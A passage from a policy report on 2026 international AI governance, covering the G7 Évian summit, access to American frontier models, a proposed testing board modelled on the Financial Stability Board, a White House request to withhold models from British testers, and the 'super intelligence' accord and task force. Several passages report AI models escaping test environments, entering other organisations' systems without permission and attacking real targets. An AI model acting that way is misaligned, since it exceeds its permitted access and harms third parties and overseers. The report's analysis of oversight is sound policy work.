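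French president Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials now recognised how dangerous frontier models could be, but he called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction. These remarks are in the version of Chan's story published after the leaders' lunch, Newsday's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Macron said he had pleaded forcefully with Washington not to keep the best AI to itself, and warned that American companies would lose value if their service could be switched off like a light. France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

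The European Commission avoided a public fight. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the leaders that European use of the best models was in America's interest too, and praised US efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The EU had reason to be tactful because it was still trying to get access to Mythos to study what the model could do.

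The Trump administration had resisted international talk of AI risk for more than a year, and now it had acted on a risk more drastically than any of these governments. They could hardly object to the principle of acting on AI risk, but they disliked that one government had decided alone, without showing its evidence, about a product their banks and hospitals might depend on. Macron and Carney took this as a reason both for shared assessment and for European and Canadian models.

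### What the leaders put in writing

The Évian summit ran from 15 to 17 June. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, Macron (2026) listed nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously, on subjects from cancer to migrant smuggling. None was about frontier AI alone, but one paragraph of the G7 leaders' statement on economic growth mentions frontier models.

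In that paragraph, the leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI further with financial supervisors, large financial institutions and technology companies. The discussions were to cover the financial sector, productivity and jobs. The leaders asked the G7's cyber expert group, which deals with cybersecurity in finance, to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices" because of recent developments in frontier models. They also encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies "in existing G7 groups".

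This went slightly beyond the Paris declaration. The leaders named frontier models, and President Trump approved a text that called for sharing information in response to them. But the text called for sharing only "as appropriate", which leaves each government to decide what it shares, and the leaders gave the work to existing groups. Bankers and cybersecurity officials need to know which weaknesses attackers are exploiting, but not necessarily whether an unreleased model can help someone make a pathogen, and the leaders did not ask anyone to find that out.

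The G7 leaders used stronger language in their *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), which supported "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes this as a general agreement on how to assess AI, but omits the stated purpose, which is to evaluate the "impact on minors' safety". The leaders had accepted common standards for testing how chatbots affect children, but had made no such agreement about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

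Macron kept the summit free of the public rows that marred earlier ones. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) credits the French president with a constructive dialogue between Trump and the other six leaders, but on "a limited number of issues". They discussed AI access mostly outside the official texts.

### Trusted partners

At the opening dinner on 15 June, several delegations raised the idea of exempting "trusted partners" from the restrictions on American models. They talked mainly with Lutnick, whose department had sent the order. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*, by Rose, Rinke and Payne, cites three diplomats on the plan. One said the partners could be countries or companies. Members would use the models to strengthen their cyberdefences against rivals such as China. Before the order, Anthropic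 had let organisations in more than 15 countries, including hospitals, power companies and water suppliers, scan their systems with Mythos, so the scheme would have partly restored earlier access.

Macron took up the idea and discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The G7 Research Group suggested that the visiting executives could argue to Trump that the United States could not keep its own networks safe without information from its allies. The White House offered little in public beyond "an open line of communication". By the end of the summit, the scheme was still under discussion and the leaders had published no rules for it.

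Those missing rules mattered because, if Washington could pick the partners and drop them at will, the partners would regain access but be no less dependent. The diplomats' accounts also left unclear whether partners would be told anything about a model's dangers or only be allowed to use it. Nine days later, Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "trusted partners", and the first organisations to regain access were American.

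### The lunch with the company heads

On 17 June the leaders spent more than two hours at lunch with about a dozen heads of AI companies. Trump brought Lutnick, the treasury secretary and the secretary of state. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as smaller ones from each of the other G7 countries. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, said the Anthropic order was in the background but nobody addressed it "head-on", according to POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026).

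Sam Altman of OpenAI told the leaders not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine". Axios' *New global order* (2026) quotes him calling for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks" and give countries a place to cooperate. Governments can agree on testing standards without seeing any particular model. The analysis is more ambitious, because an impartial body can't judge what models can do without access to them or to reliable results. Altman did not explain who would grant that access, and reminded the leaders that OpenAI was an American company governed by American law.

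Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally work closely with other democracies. Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" and favoured a broader coalition. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Amodei wanted the coalition to cover structured access to frontier models, trade in chips and components that excludes China, and joint work against the risks of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. Carney agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, despite the talk of diversifying a few days earlier. Canada may have wanted both a place in the American system and an alternative to fall back on.

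Altman's forum sounds more international than the other two proposals, but OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, made it sound less so after the lunch. He told reporters that the United States would lead the process and that common standards could be a "pathway" to "continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Presumably, a country that accepted the standards would find it easier to keep its access than one that rejected them.

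Mensch had a similar worry. He told POLITICO that the best way for a company to become "unassailable" outside the United States is "by owning the standards and enforcing them". He described the American pitch as a request to trust the Americans to set standards and then export them. Whoever writes a testing standard chooses which dangers count, which tests measure them and what score is good enough. If the tests require huge amounts of computing, or follow procedures the big American companies already use, those companies pay almost nothing extra to comply, while a smaller rival may have to rebuild its whole process. Other governments would then buy from the companies that had passed.

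Mensch runs one of those rivals, so the warning served Mistral's interests, just as an American-led system with open access to allied markets would serve Anthropic's and Google's. The warning could still be right. How much weight it deserves depends on who can change the standard later and whether foreign institutes can run the tests themselves, and the proposals at the lunch left both questions open. A standard without the American companies would also have little to apply to. Brookings, the Washington think tank, argued that the G7 should accept the executives' offer of standards but make them enforceable. To do that, the Trump administration would have had to go much further than its executive order of two weeks earlier, which asked for voluntary testing.

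### The meeting planned for September

Macron told reporters after the lunch that "a number of democracies" would build a platform for cooperation on the risks of AI. They would use it to set common standards and to share what they learned about threats to cybersecurity and to security more broadly, and about ways of dealing with them. "This is exactly what we have agreed upon," he said. Ministers would meet in September to "finalize this work", and several leaders would also meet.

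Others at the lunch confirmed part of this. Lehane saw a "coalescing" around some kind of forum, and Aidan Gomez of the Canadian company Cohere told the Associated Press that "the consensus was we need something". Trump called the meeting "excellent" and said that AI was "both great and could be bad", but did not mention a platform in the remarks that Axios reported. According to Axios, American officials had discussed a US-led effort to coordinate standards.

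The leaders did not mention the September meeting on frontier models in either the growth statement or the call on minors. The call did ask ministers to assess progress on children's online safety by the end of the year, so the leaders could set a written deadline when they all wanted one. Macron gave the September date, and POLITICO also reported that a ministerial meeting was planned. Nobody had settled which democracies would belong to the platform, whether it would be permanent or who would lead it. Macron spoke of standards that the members would set jointly, while Hassabis and Lehane had described a process led by the United States. The ministers had until September to establish whether these were the same plan.

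## September 2026: two plans for testing before release

The ministers' meeting that Macron had announced for September probably took place on the 22nd. That day, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked with his G7 counterparts about an international "technology stability board". The board would evaluate AI models before companies release them, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

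The meeting The Canadian Press describes appears to be the first of the two at which Le Hénanff sought agreement on a high-level group, because the month and subject match. This is an inference, as the report names no participant except Solomon and does not mention Le Hénanff or a French text. She proposed the group to the ministers again in October, so they evidently had not settled the matter in September.

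Under both the French and Canadian plans, governments would have assessed frontier models together. France wanted a group of senior officials within the G7, which the members could set up without founding an institution. Solomon described a separate organisation, possibly with more members, and had discussed AI safety with other G20 countries the Friday before. His plan also depended more on the companies, which would have to hand over their unreleased models.

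Canada does not seem to have meant the board as a rival to the French group. On 23 September, Solomon said his government was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*.

### Public alarm and the Security Council

Warnings about the danger of AI to humans had caused alarm around the world in the weeks before the ministers spoke, and more than 20 national leaders, including Australia's Anthony Albanese, signed a joint statement urging greater oversight, according to AAP's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026). When an interviewer asked Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, about a warning from a former Anthropic researcher, he agreed that the risks had grown and said countries must build up their defences (Stan, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden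 their defences against AI*, 2026).

On 23 September the UN Security Council held a session on the risks of AI. France, which presided over the Council that month, invited four experts to open it: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. FrenchWeb's *À l’ONU, les patrons de l’IA prennent place à la table* (2026) describes what they asked for.

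Bengio rejected the companies' usual excuse that each must hurry because its rivals do. He called for independent evaluations, official authorisation of the most advanced systems and legal liability for developers. Altman replied that OpenAI had already slowed some of its work and could do so again. He wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, reporting incidents and verifying safeguards, but said they should not entrench established companies. Mensch had raised the same worry about American standards in June.

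Amodei offered to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, with access like a food inspector's, and wanted development to be slow enough to allow time for testing. As FrenchWeb pointed out, his offer left open who would appoint the inspectors, what they would see and who could enforce their conclusions. A food inspector can close a kitchen, but no government institute outside the EU had comparable power over a frontier model.

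The European governments at the meeting wanted public control, though in different forms. France defended an international framework and said that a few companies in a handful of countries could not be left to develop AI on their own. Denmark asked for regulation of the big technology companies, and Latvia for an informal group of experts to support the Council. Greece thought the Council should keep to peace and security and leave technical rules to other bodies. Britain argued that governments' first duty was to protect their citizens and that they could not leave this to private companies. It demanded to see what developers were actually doing. By then, Britain's institute had gone at least two weeks without access to Anthropic's newest Mythos model.

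### The Financial Stability Board as a model

The comparison between Solomon's board and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) came from Carney. According to The Canadian Press, the prime minister had spoken the week before in favour of an international body for technology modelled on the FSB. He chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018, first as governor of the Bank of Canada and then as governor of the Bank of England.

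The G20 set up the FSB in 2009, after the financial crisis, to replace a smaller forum that the G7 had founded ten years earlier. Its members include finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators from 24 countries and territories, among them the United States, China and Russia. The EU, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank also belong, as do the international committees that write detailed financial rules. The FSB has a small staff in Basel.

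The FSB looks for weak points in the world's financial system and coordinates the work of those committees. The best known is the Basel Committee, which decides how much capital banks should hold against losses. The FSB then checks whether its members have put the agreed rules into practice, partly through peer review. A team of officials from other members examines a country's regulation, questions its authorities and drafts a report, which the members discuss before the FSB publishes the final version. The FSB reviewed the United States this way in 2013.

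The FSB's recommendations are not binding, because its charter creates no legal rights or obligations. Its members decide by consensus, so any large member can hold up a decision. A government that ignores a recommendation can expect public criticism from its peers and perhaps nervousness among investors. But once a government has accepted a rule, its regulators can enforce it, because they license banks, inspect their books and can fine or close them.

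Several of these features would suit AI, most obviously the division between common standards and national supervision. Member governments could agree on how to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks, and their own institutes could run the tests. The International Network's guide to good practice, completed in July, is an early version of such a standard. For peer review, Japanese and Canadian experts could, for instance, examine how UK AISI tests models and publish their criticisms. They wouldn't need access to unreleased models. Such reviews would also be close to the talks that Washington had accepted in the Paris declaration.

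The FSB's rules for the largest banks are another useful precedent. Each year it publishes a list of about 30 banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system, and these banks must hold extra capital. Under FSB standards, a listed bank's home regulators also form a standing group with regulators from the other countries where it matters most, to plan for its failure and exchange confidential information. The equivalent for AI would be a group for each leading developer, hosted by the American authorities and joined by the other governments whose hospitals and banks use its models. There are few enough frontier developers to make that practical. However, a bank's home regulator still holds most of the information, as CAISI would in these groups.

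Solomon most wanted the board to evaluate models before release, which is the feature with the least precedent at the FSB. The FSB does not examine individual banks' books or approve their products, because national regulators do that. If Canada copied the FSB closely, the board would review the organisations that test models but would not test models itself. To do its own testing, the board would need specialists, secure computers and agreements with the companies, and it would resemble an international version of the UK AISI more than the FSB.

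The comparison is weakest on enforcement. The FSB can manage without legal powers because its members' regulators have them. Among the AI institutes, only the EU's AI Office does. An AI board would therefore be a voluntary body, and most of its members would also lack legal powers. If Anthropic or OpenAI declined to submit a model, the board could complain to a national institute, but the institute couldn't compel the company either.

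Financial standards also take years. In 2015, the FSB finished its rule on how much loss-absorbing debt the largest banks must carry, and the full requirement took effect only in 2022. AI models can become much better at hacking within a few months. A board could probably update a set of tests faster than regulators can rebuild banks' balance sheets, but it would need to let its technical staff make changes without waiting for unanimous approval.

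Carney's comparison with the FSB is politically useful because the FSB grew out of a G7 forum into a body that includes China. A small group of allies could likewise start the work and admit others later. China's participation would matter because Moonshot and other Chinese companies publish strong open-weight models, which an agreement among G7 governments would not cover. The United States would have to take part from the start, however, because nearly all the unreleased models worth testing are American.

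The board still did not exist on 3 December, when Solomon told reporters at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that Canada wanted something set up very quickly because AI safety and cybersecurity were urgent (Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

### The White House request

On 24 September, two days after Solomon spoke of testing before release, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. They cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

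The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. Most accounts of the request mention only the British institute, but *Washington refuse qu’Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA* (Taurel, 2026) describes it as covering independent evaluators in general, with UK AISI as the example. If that is right, private testing organisations would also have had to wait.

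The senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A model that is good at hacking can find unknown flaws in the software that American agencies, banks and power companies use. If the US government gets the model first, it can look for those flaws and repair them. Every additional organisation with the model is another place from which someone could steal it or learn what it has found. UK AISI's accident in July, when agents it was testing attacked real targets, made that worry more plausible, although the official did not cite it in the published remarks.

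The argument has less force for models that the public can already use. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. Anyone with an account, including a hostile government's hackers, could start using them that day. The British testers would have asked for versions with reduced safeguards, which are more dangerous, so Washington could still have had a reason to go first. But it would have been guarding against a small team in an allied government while the companies sold the same models worldwide.

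The official also argued that the United States should go first "because they're American companies", and said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But UK AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June. The policy was therefore either newer than the official implied, or it had previously required only that the Americans start first, which left the British enough time to finish before release.

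### How the companies and the British responded

In her account of the request, Stan noted Politico's report that Anthropic appeared to have complied. Its newest Mythos model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had come out by 9 September. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time UK AISI had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to add more US and foreign partners as quickly as possible. It had said nearly the same about Mythos 5 at the end of June, after the Commerce Department lifted its export controls.

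The news about Mythos 5.1 came out more than two weeks before Politico's article, which suggests that the White House made its request earlier in the month or that Anthropic had anticipated it. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. UK AISI published findings on another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, in September, so it still had some access to OpenAI's recent work.

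Both companies were formally free to refuse. In July a White House official had said that the government does not approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz (2026)). But both companies had seen the government act against a release it disliked. In June a letter from the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to switch off its best models. A company that had lost its main product for more than two weeks would think hard before refusing a request from the same administration.

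The British government avoided a public quarrel. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model, and Narayan worked on the problem privately. Trump and Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had met at the UN on 22 September, two days before Politico published its report. At the UN, Burnham promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek common international safety standards, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

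### A delay or a bar

Politico reported that the White House asked the companies to wait until the American tests were over before giving UK AISI their models. Some later accounts were stronger. Butcher wrote that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing, and the Daily Telegraph, according to The Straits Times, described a request not to share models with the British "before release".

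These descriptions differ less than they seem to, because a long enough delay would keep the British from testing before release, just as a bar would. Suppose a company allows 30 days for outside testing before release, the most that Trump's June executive order asked for, and the Americans use all of them. The British then receive the model on the day it goes on sale, unless the company postpones the launch for them, at some cost to itself. If the Americans need only ten days, UK AISI has 20 days left.

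Other governments could not tell which was more likely. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration had drafted a framework for vetting models before release and reviewed it with Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others on 4 August, but had no plans to publish it. Only the companies that chose to take part would know the details. Politico's sources gave no time limit for the American review, and the request, as reported, did not include a promise to pass the results to London.

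The delay in effect barred pre-deployment testing of Mythos 5.1. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model without sending it to the institute. A test after release would still have had some value, because Anthropic runs its models on its own computers and can add a filter or withdraw a model if a tester finds a serious flaw, as it did in June. But customers would have been using the flawed model in the meantime, and the institute would have lost its chance to influence the release decision.

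The restriction lasted about a month. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision after Narayan's lobbying, and that UK AISI would again have access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The first reports had not mentioned Google DeepMind, so the request may have gone to more companies than Politico named. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately answered Reuters' questions.

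Britain recovered its access by approaching Washington privately. There was no new G7 arrangement and no published guarantee that the White House would not ask again. Britain's institute also had unusually good arguments, after almost three years of finding faults that the companies wanted to know about. The reports of the reversal did not mention the French, Canadian or Japanese institutes.

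## October 2026: the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump told the UN General Assembly that artificial intelligence needed a different name, in the same week that France raised the risks of AI at the UN Security Council. He thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake and preferred "super intelligence". Within two weeks he had made the term official, signed a safety accord with six technology companies and announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The White House mentioned the task force in its reply to France in November.

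### The order on terminology

Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence", which he had used at the UN, won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. On 29 September he then signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order requiring federal agencies to use the new term in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, and applies only as far as the law allows.

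For now, the new term "super intelligence" means the same as "artificial intelligence" in existing federal law, as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* notes. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, so it covers a bank's fraud filter as well as Claude Mythos 5.

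AI researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for a system that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the official usage more aspirational than accurate. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new legal definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the old one.

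The order mostly changed the labels on agencies' AI work. By the next day NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, had a web page headed "Super intelligence", which still listed testing, evaluation and standards as NIST's work. In November the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office's mission and existing programmes stayed the same.

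The US government also told its diplomats to use the term, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. The term could therefore come up in negotiations over G7 texts, which had so far referred to "advanced AI" or "frontier" models.

### The White House accord

On the day he signed the order, Trump hosted a lunch for technology executives at the White House, and six of them signed a short document with him: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. Trump calls the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft, which has a testing agreement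 with CAISI, did not sign, and neither did any foreign developer.

The accord says companies should make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. The companies had good reason to promise this, because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed accidents during testing. In four cases reported by Anthropic, Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the companies' disclosures with this part of the accord.

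On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far.

Under the accord, companies that train and release frontier models should set up four layers of checks:

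- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
- A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

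Suppose a company has a filter meant to stop its model from giving laboratory instructions for a dangerous virus. Engineers run the filter and record what it blocks. The internal team might send it forbidden requests to see what gets through, and check whether anyone has fixed a gap found last month. The auditor could repeat some of that work without answering to the same managers, and the directors would read both sets of findings. If executives ignored a warning, as they reportedly did at OpenAI, the directors would have another way to hear about it.

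American companies already check their financial accounts in a similar way, with internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside accounting firm and a committee of directors. But the law requires listed companies to have an outside audit, someone else writes the accounting rules, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. The AI companies have so far accepted only the outline of such a system. They agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*. They would therefore write the rules for their own audits and apparently find their own auditors.

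The auditor would also have a narrower job than UK AISI. It would assess whether a company's controls work, and a careful auditor would probably do so by attacking the safeguards. But it could do this without learning how well the model hacks when the safeguards are off, which is what a government preparing its defences most needs to know. None of the four layers gives any government, American or foreign, a role, and the findings go to the company's own directors.

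Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories promised to carry out its steps whether or not they became law, and accepted that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* took this to mean that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. Duball concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

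Duball's reading fits better with what the administration said that day. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump has also opposed efforts to slow AI development, arguing that restrictions could give China an advantage, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026).

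The accord could still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can act against a company that deceives its customers about its practices. A developer that advertised independent audits and never held any might face FTC action. Enforcement would be weak, because the promises are loosely worded and a company could call almost any outside review an audit.

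David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that thanks to the president the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who had asked the week before for development slow enough to allow testing, signed the accord but stressed that it was only "a start". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Amodei's description seems the most accurate, because the companies had not yet written the standards an auditor would apply.

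### Four officials and a post

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Sunday 4 October in a Truth Social post, presenting it as a sequel to the accord. He tasked it with coordinating the federal government's effort "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). It was also meant to protect Americans' interests, improve their lives and coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies.

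Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. His office oversees the American intelligence agencies. The Jerusalem Post described him as the administration's "AI czar". He once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*). That experience may be useful because the accord borrows heavily from financial auditing.

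The other three members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the agency in charge of federal hiring rules; and Emil Michael, the chief technology officer at the Pentagon. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

News reports of the founding cite only Trump's post, which sets out the Force's remit in a few sentences. They mention no order creating the Force, and no staff, budget or legal powers. They also differ on whether it includes anyone besides the four officials. Fortune calls the four members of the task force, while Gulf News calls them its leadership team, which would imply that other people work under them. By comparison, the terminology order has signed clauses with deadlines, and the accord has a text that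 its signatories can be held to in public.

A president can form such a group without Congress, but cannot give its members authority over companies beyond what the law provides. The Force's influence therefore comes from the posts its members already hold and from their access to Trump. Ferguson's commission can investigate a company and demand documents. Michael's department buys AI systems and can set conditions in its contracts. Both could do these things before October, though the Force may make it easier for them to act together.

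The government did need coordination. In June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. In September the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked companies to hold back models from British testers, and a few weeks later the administration changed its mind. Several agencies were testing models, each for its own purposes. The June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, had already stated that advanced AI called for "coordinated action across executive departments". A small group with direct access to the president could settle disputes between agencies and tell companies and allies which office spoke for the government.

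But the membership is odd for that purpose. Neither the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and controls exports, nor the National Cyber Director is among the four members, though their decisions had caused allied governments the most trouble that year. In his post, as reported, Trump did not explain how the Force relates to CAISI, which may take direction from it or carry on under the Commerce Department. Clayton's new role suggests that the White House regards AI mainly as a matter of national security. At the White House lunch he said the consensus was that American leadership in AI mattered most for national security, which puts speed ahead of caution.

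Outsiders soon began to suggest an agenda. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) presents the priorities set out by Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank. They include self-regulation, the security of open-weight models and talks between the United States and China. The last two would fill gaps in the accord, because no Chinese developer signed it and the outside audits would do nothing about a model like Kimi K3 once anyone can download it.

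### Testing

By early December the Force had published no widely reported evaluation of a model. This is weak evidence about its private work, because a group under the intelligence director could work for months without publishing anything. But Trump did not assign it to test models, and other parts of the government already had that task.

CAISI tests models under its agreements with the companies. The June order also gave a role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the NSA, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA are to develop a secret set of tests that determines which models count as frontier models. The NSA will then run the tests on new models and tell developers and researchers the results "as appropriate". A company will be able to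 ask whether a model it is still building will probably qualify, so that it does not accidentally release a frontier model before the government has seen it.

An earlier draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model instead of 30, according to giga.law's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. The shorter period suits companies that want to release quickly.

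The NSA is one of the agencies Clayton oversees as intelligence director, so he may well see its findings, with or without the Force. The scheme also focuses on what a model could do to computer systems. If the Force wanted a view on biological weapons or loss of control, it would have to ask CAISI, the Energy Department or the companies.

### Standards

Trump did not ask the Force to write standards either. NIST writes technical guidance, and the accord leaves standards for frontier safety to the companies. In June, before Clayton's confirmation hearing, the administration had also given the intelligence director a share of some security work. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the director, the secretary of war and the head of the NSA were to draw up baseline practices for AI security and standard methods for testing AI in high-security systems. Those methods are for systems the government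 uses, so they would not establish when a company's public model is safe enough to release.

The Force might gain a larger role if the industry sets up a body to police itself. Daws reports that the Force is supposed to implement the accord with the frontier developers, and that Clayton may let them set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton knows this model from finance, where most American stockbrokers must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes rules for its members, inspects them and fines those that break the rules. The SEC supervises it and must approve most of its rules.

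Such a body for AI could be much stronger than the accord, because it could employ its own inspectors and punish a company that skipped an audit. But the financial version works because the law obliges brokers to join and gives a public regulator final authority. Congress would probably have to pass a similar law for AI, because otherwise a developer that disliked a ruling could leave. The companies may also need assurances under competition law, since rivals that agree on when to release products could face an antitrust case. Ferguson's commission enforces that law, which may be one reason he is on the Force.

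### Incident reports

Nobody has publicly assigned the Force to collect incident reports. Under the accord, a company's control teams and auditors report problems to its board, and the companies did not promise to report them to the government. The escapes from test environments became public because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI chose to disclose them. Anthropic promised in June, before the Force existed, to notify the US government of serious jailbreaks, but that promise applied only to Anthropic.

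This is a more serious gap than the lack of testing, because no other part of the government clearly fills it. If one company's model finds an unexpected way out of its test environment, the other five signatories would want to know within days, since their own environments may have the same weakness. The companies could tell one another at the regular meetings the accord provides for. A hospital or a power company could not count on hearing about it, although Trump included providers of critical infrastructure among the groups the Force should deal with. The Force could ask companies for reports without a new law, and it could then pass on warnings.

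### Foreign governments

Trump's list of groups for the Force to deal with does not include foreign governments. Clayton can still speak to them, but allies have no promise of a seat, a contact point or access to the Force's findings.

In mid-October, the government's AI policy website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, listed a science programme and an AI competition for schools among its initiatives, but not the Force. It stated that whoever built the largest "ecosystem" would set the global standards, and it presented the export of American technology, "from chips to models to standards", to allies and partners as one of its policies. Under this policy, other governments were customers for American standards, which was Arthur Mensch's complaint at the Évian lunch.

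The administration did make AI agreements with other countries that autumn. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, citing the Financial Times, reported in November that the United States and eight partners would work together to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. Protecting the supply of AI technology is different from telling partners what a new American model can do.

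If the Force did share findings abroad, Clayton's existing intelligence channels would be the obvious route. They are secure, and officials on both sides already trust them with secrets. But they give some G7 countries closer access than others. The closest arrangement, the Five Eyes, links the United States with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so it includes only two of the other six G7 countries. France, Germany, Italy and Japan would depend on separate arrangements with Washington, and the Americans could decide case by case what to pass on.

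## 20 October 2026: what France proposed

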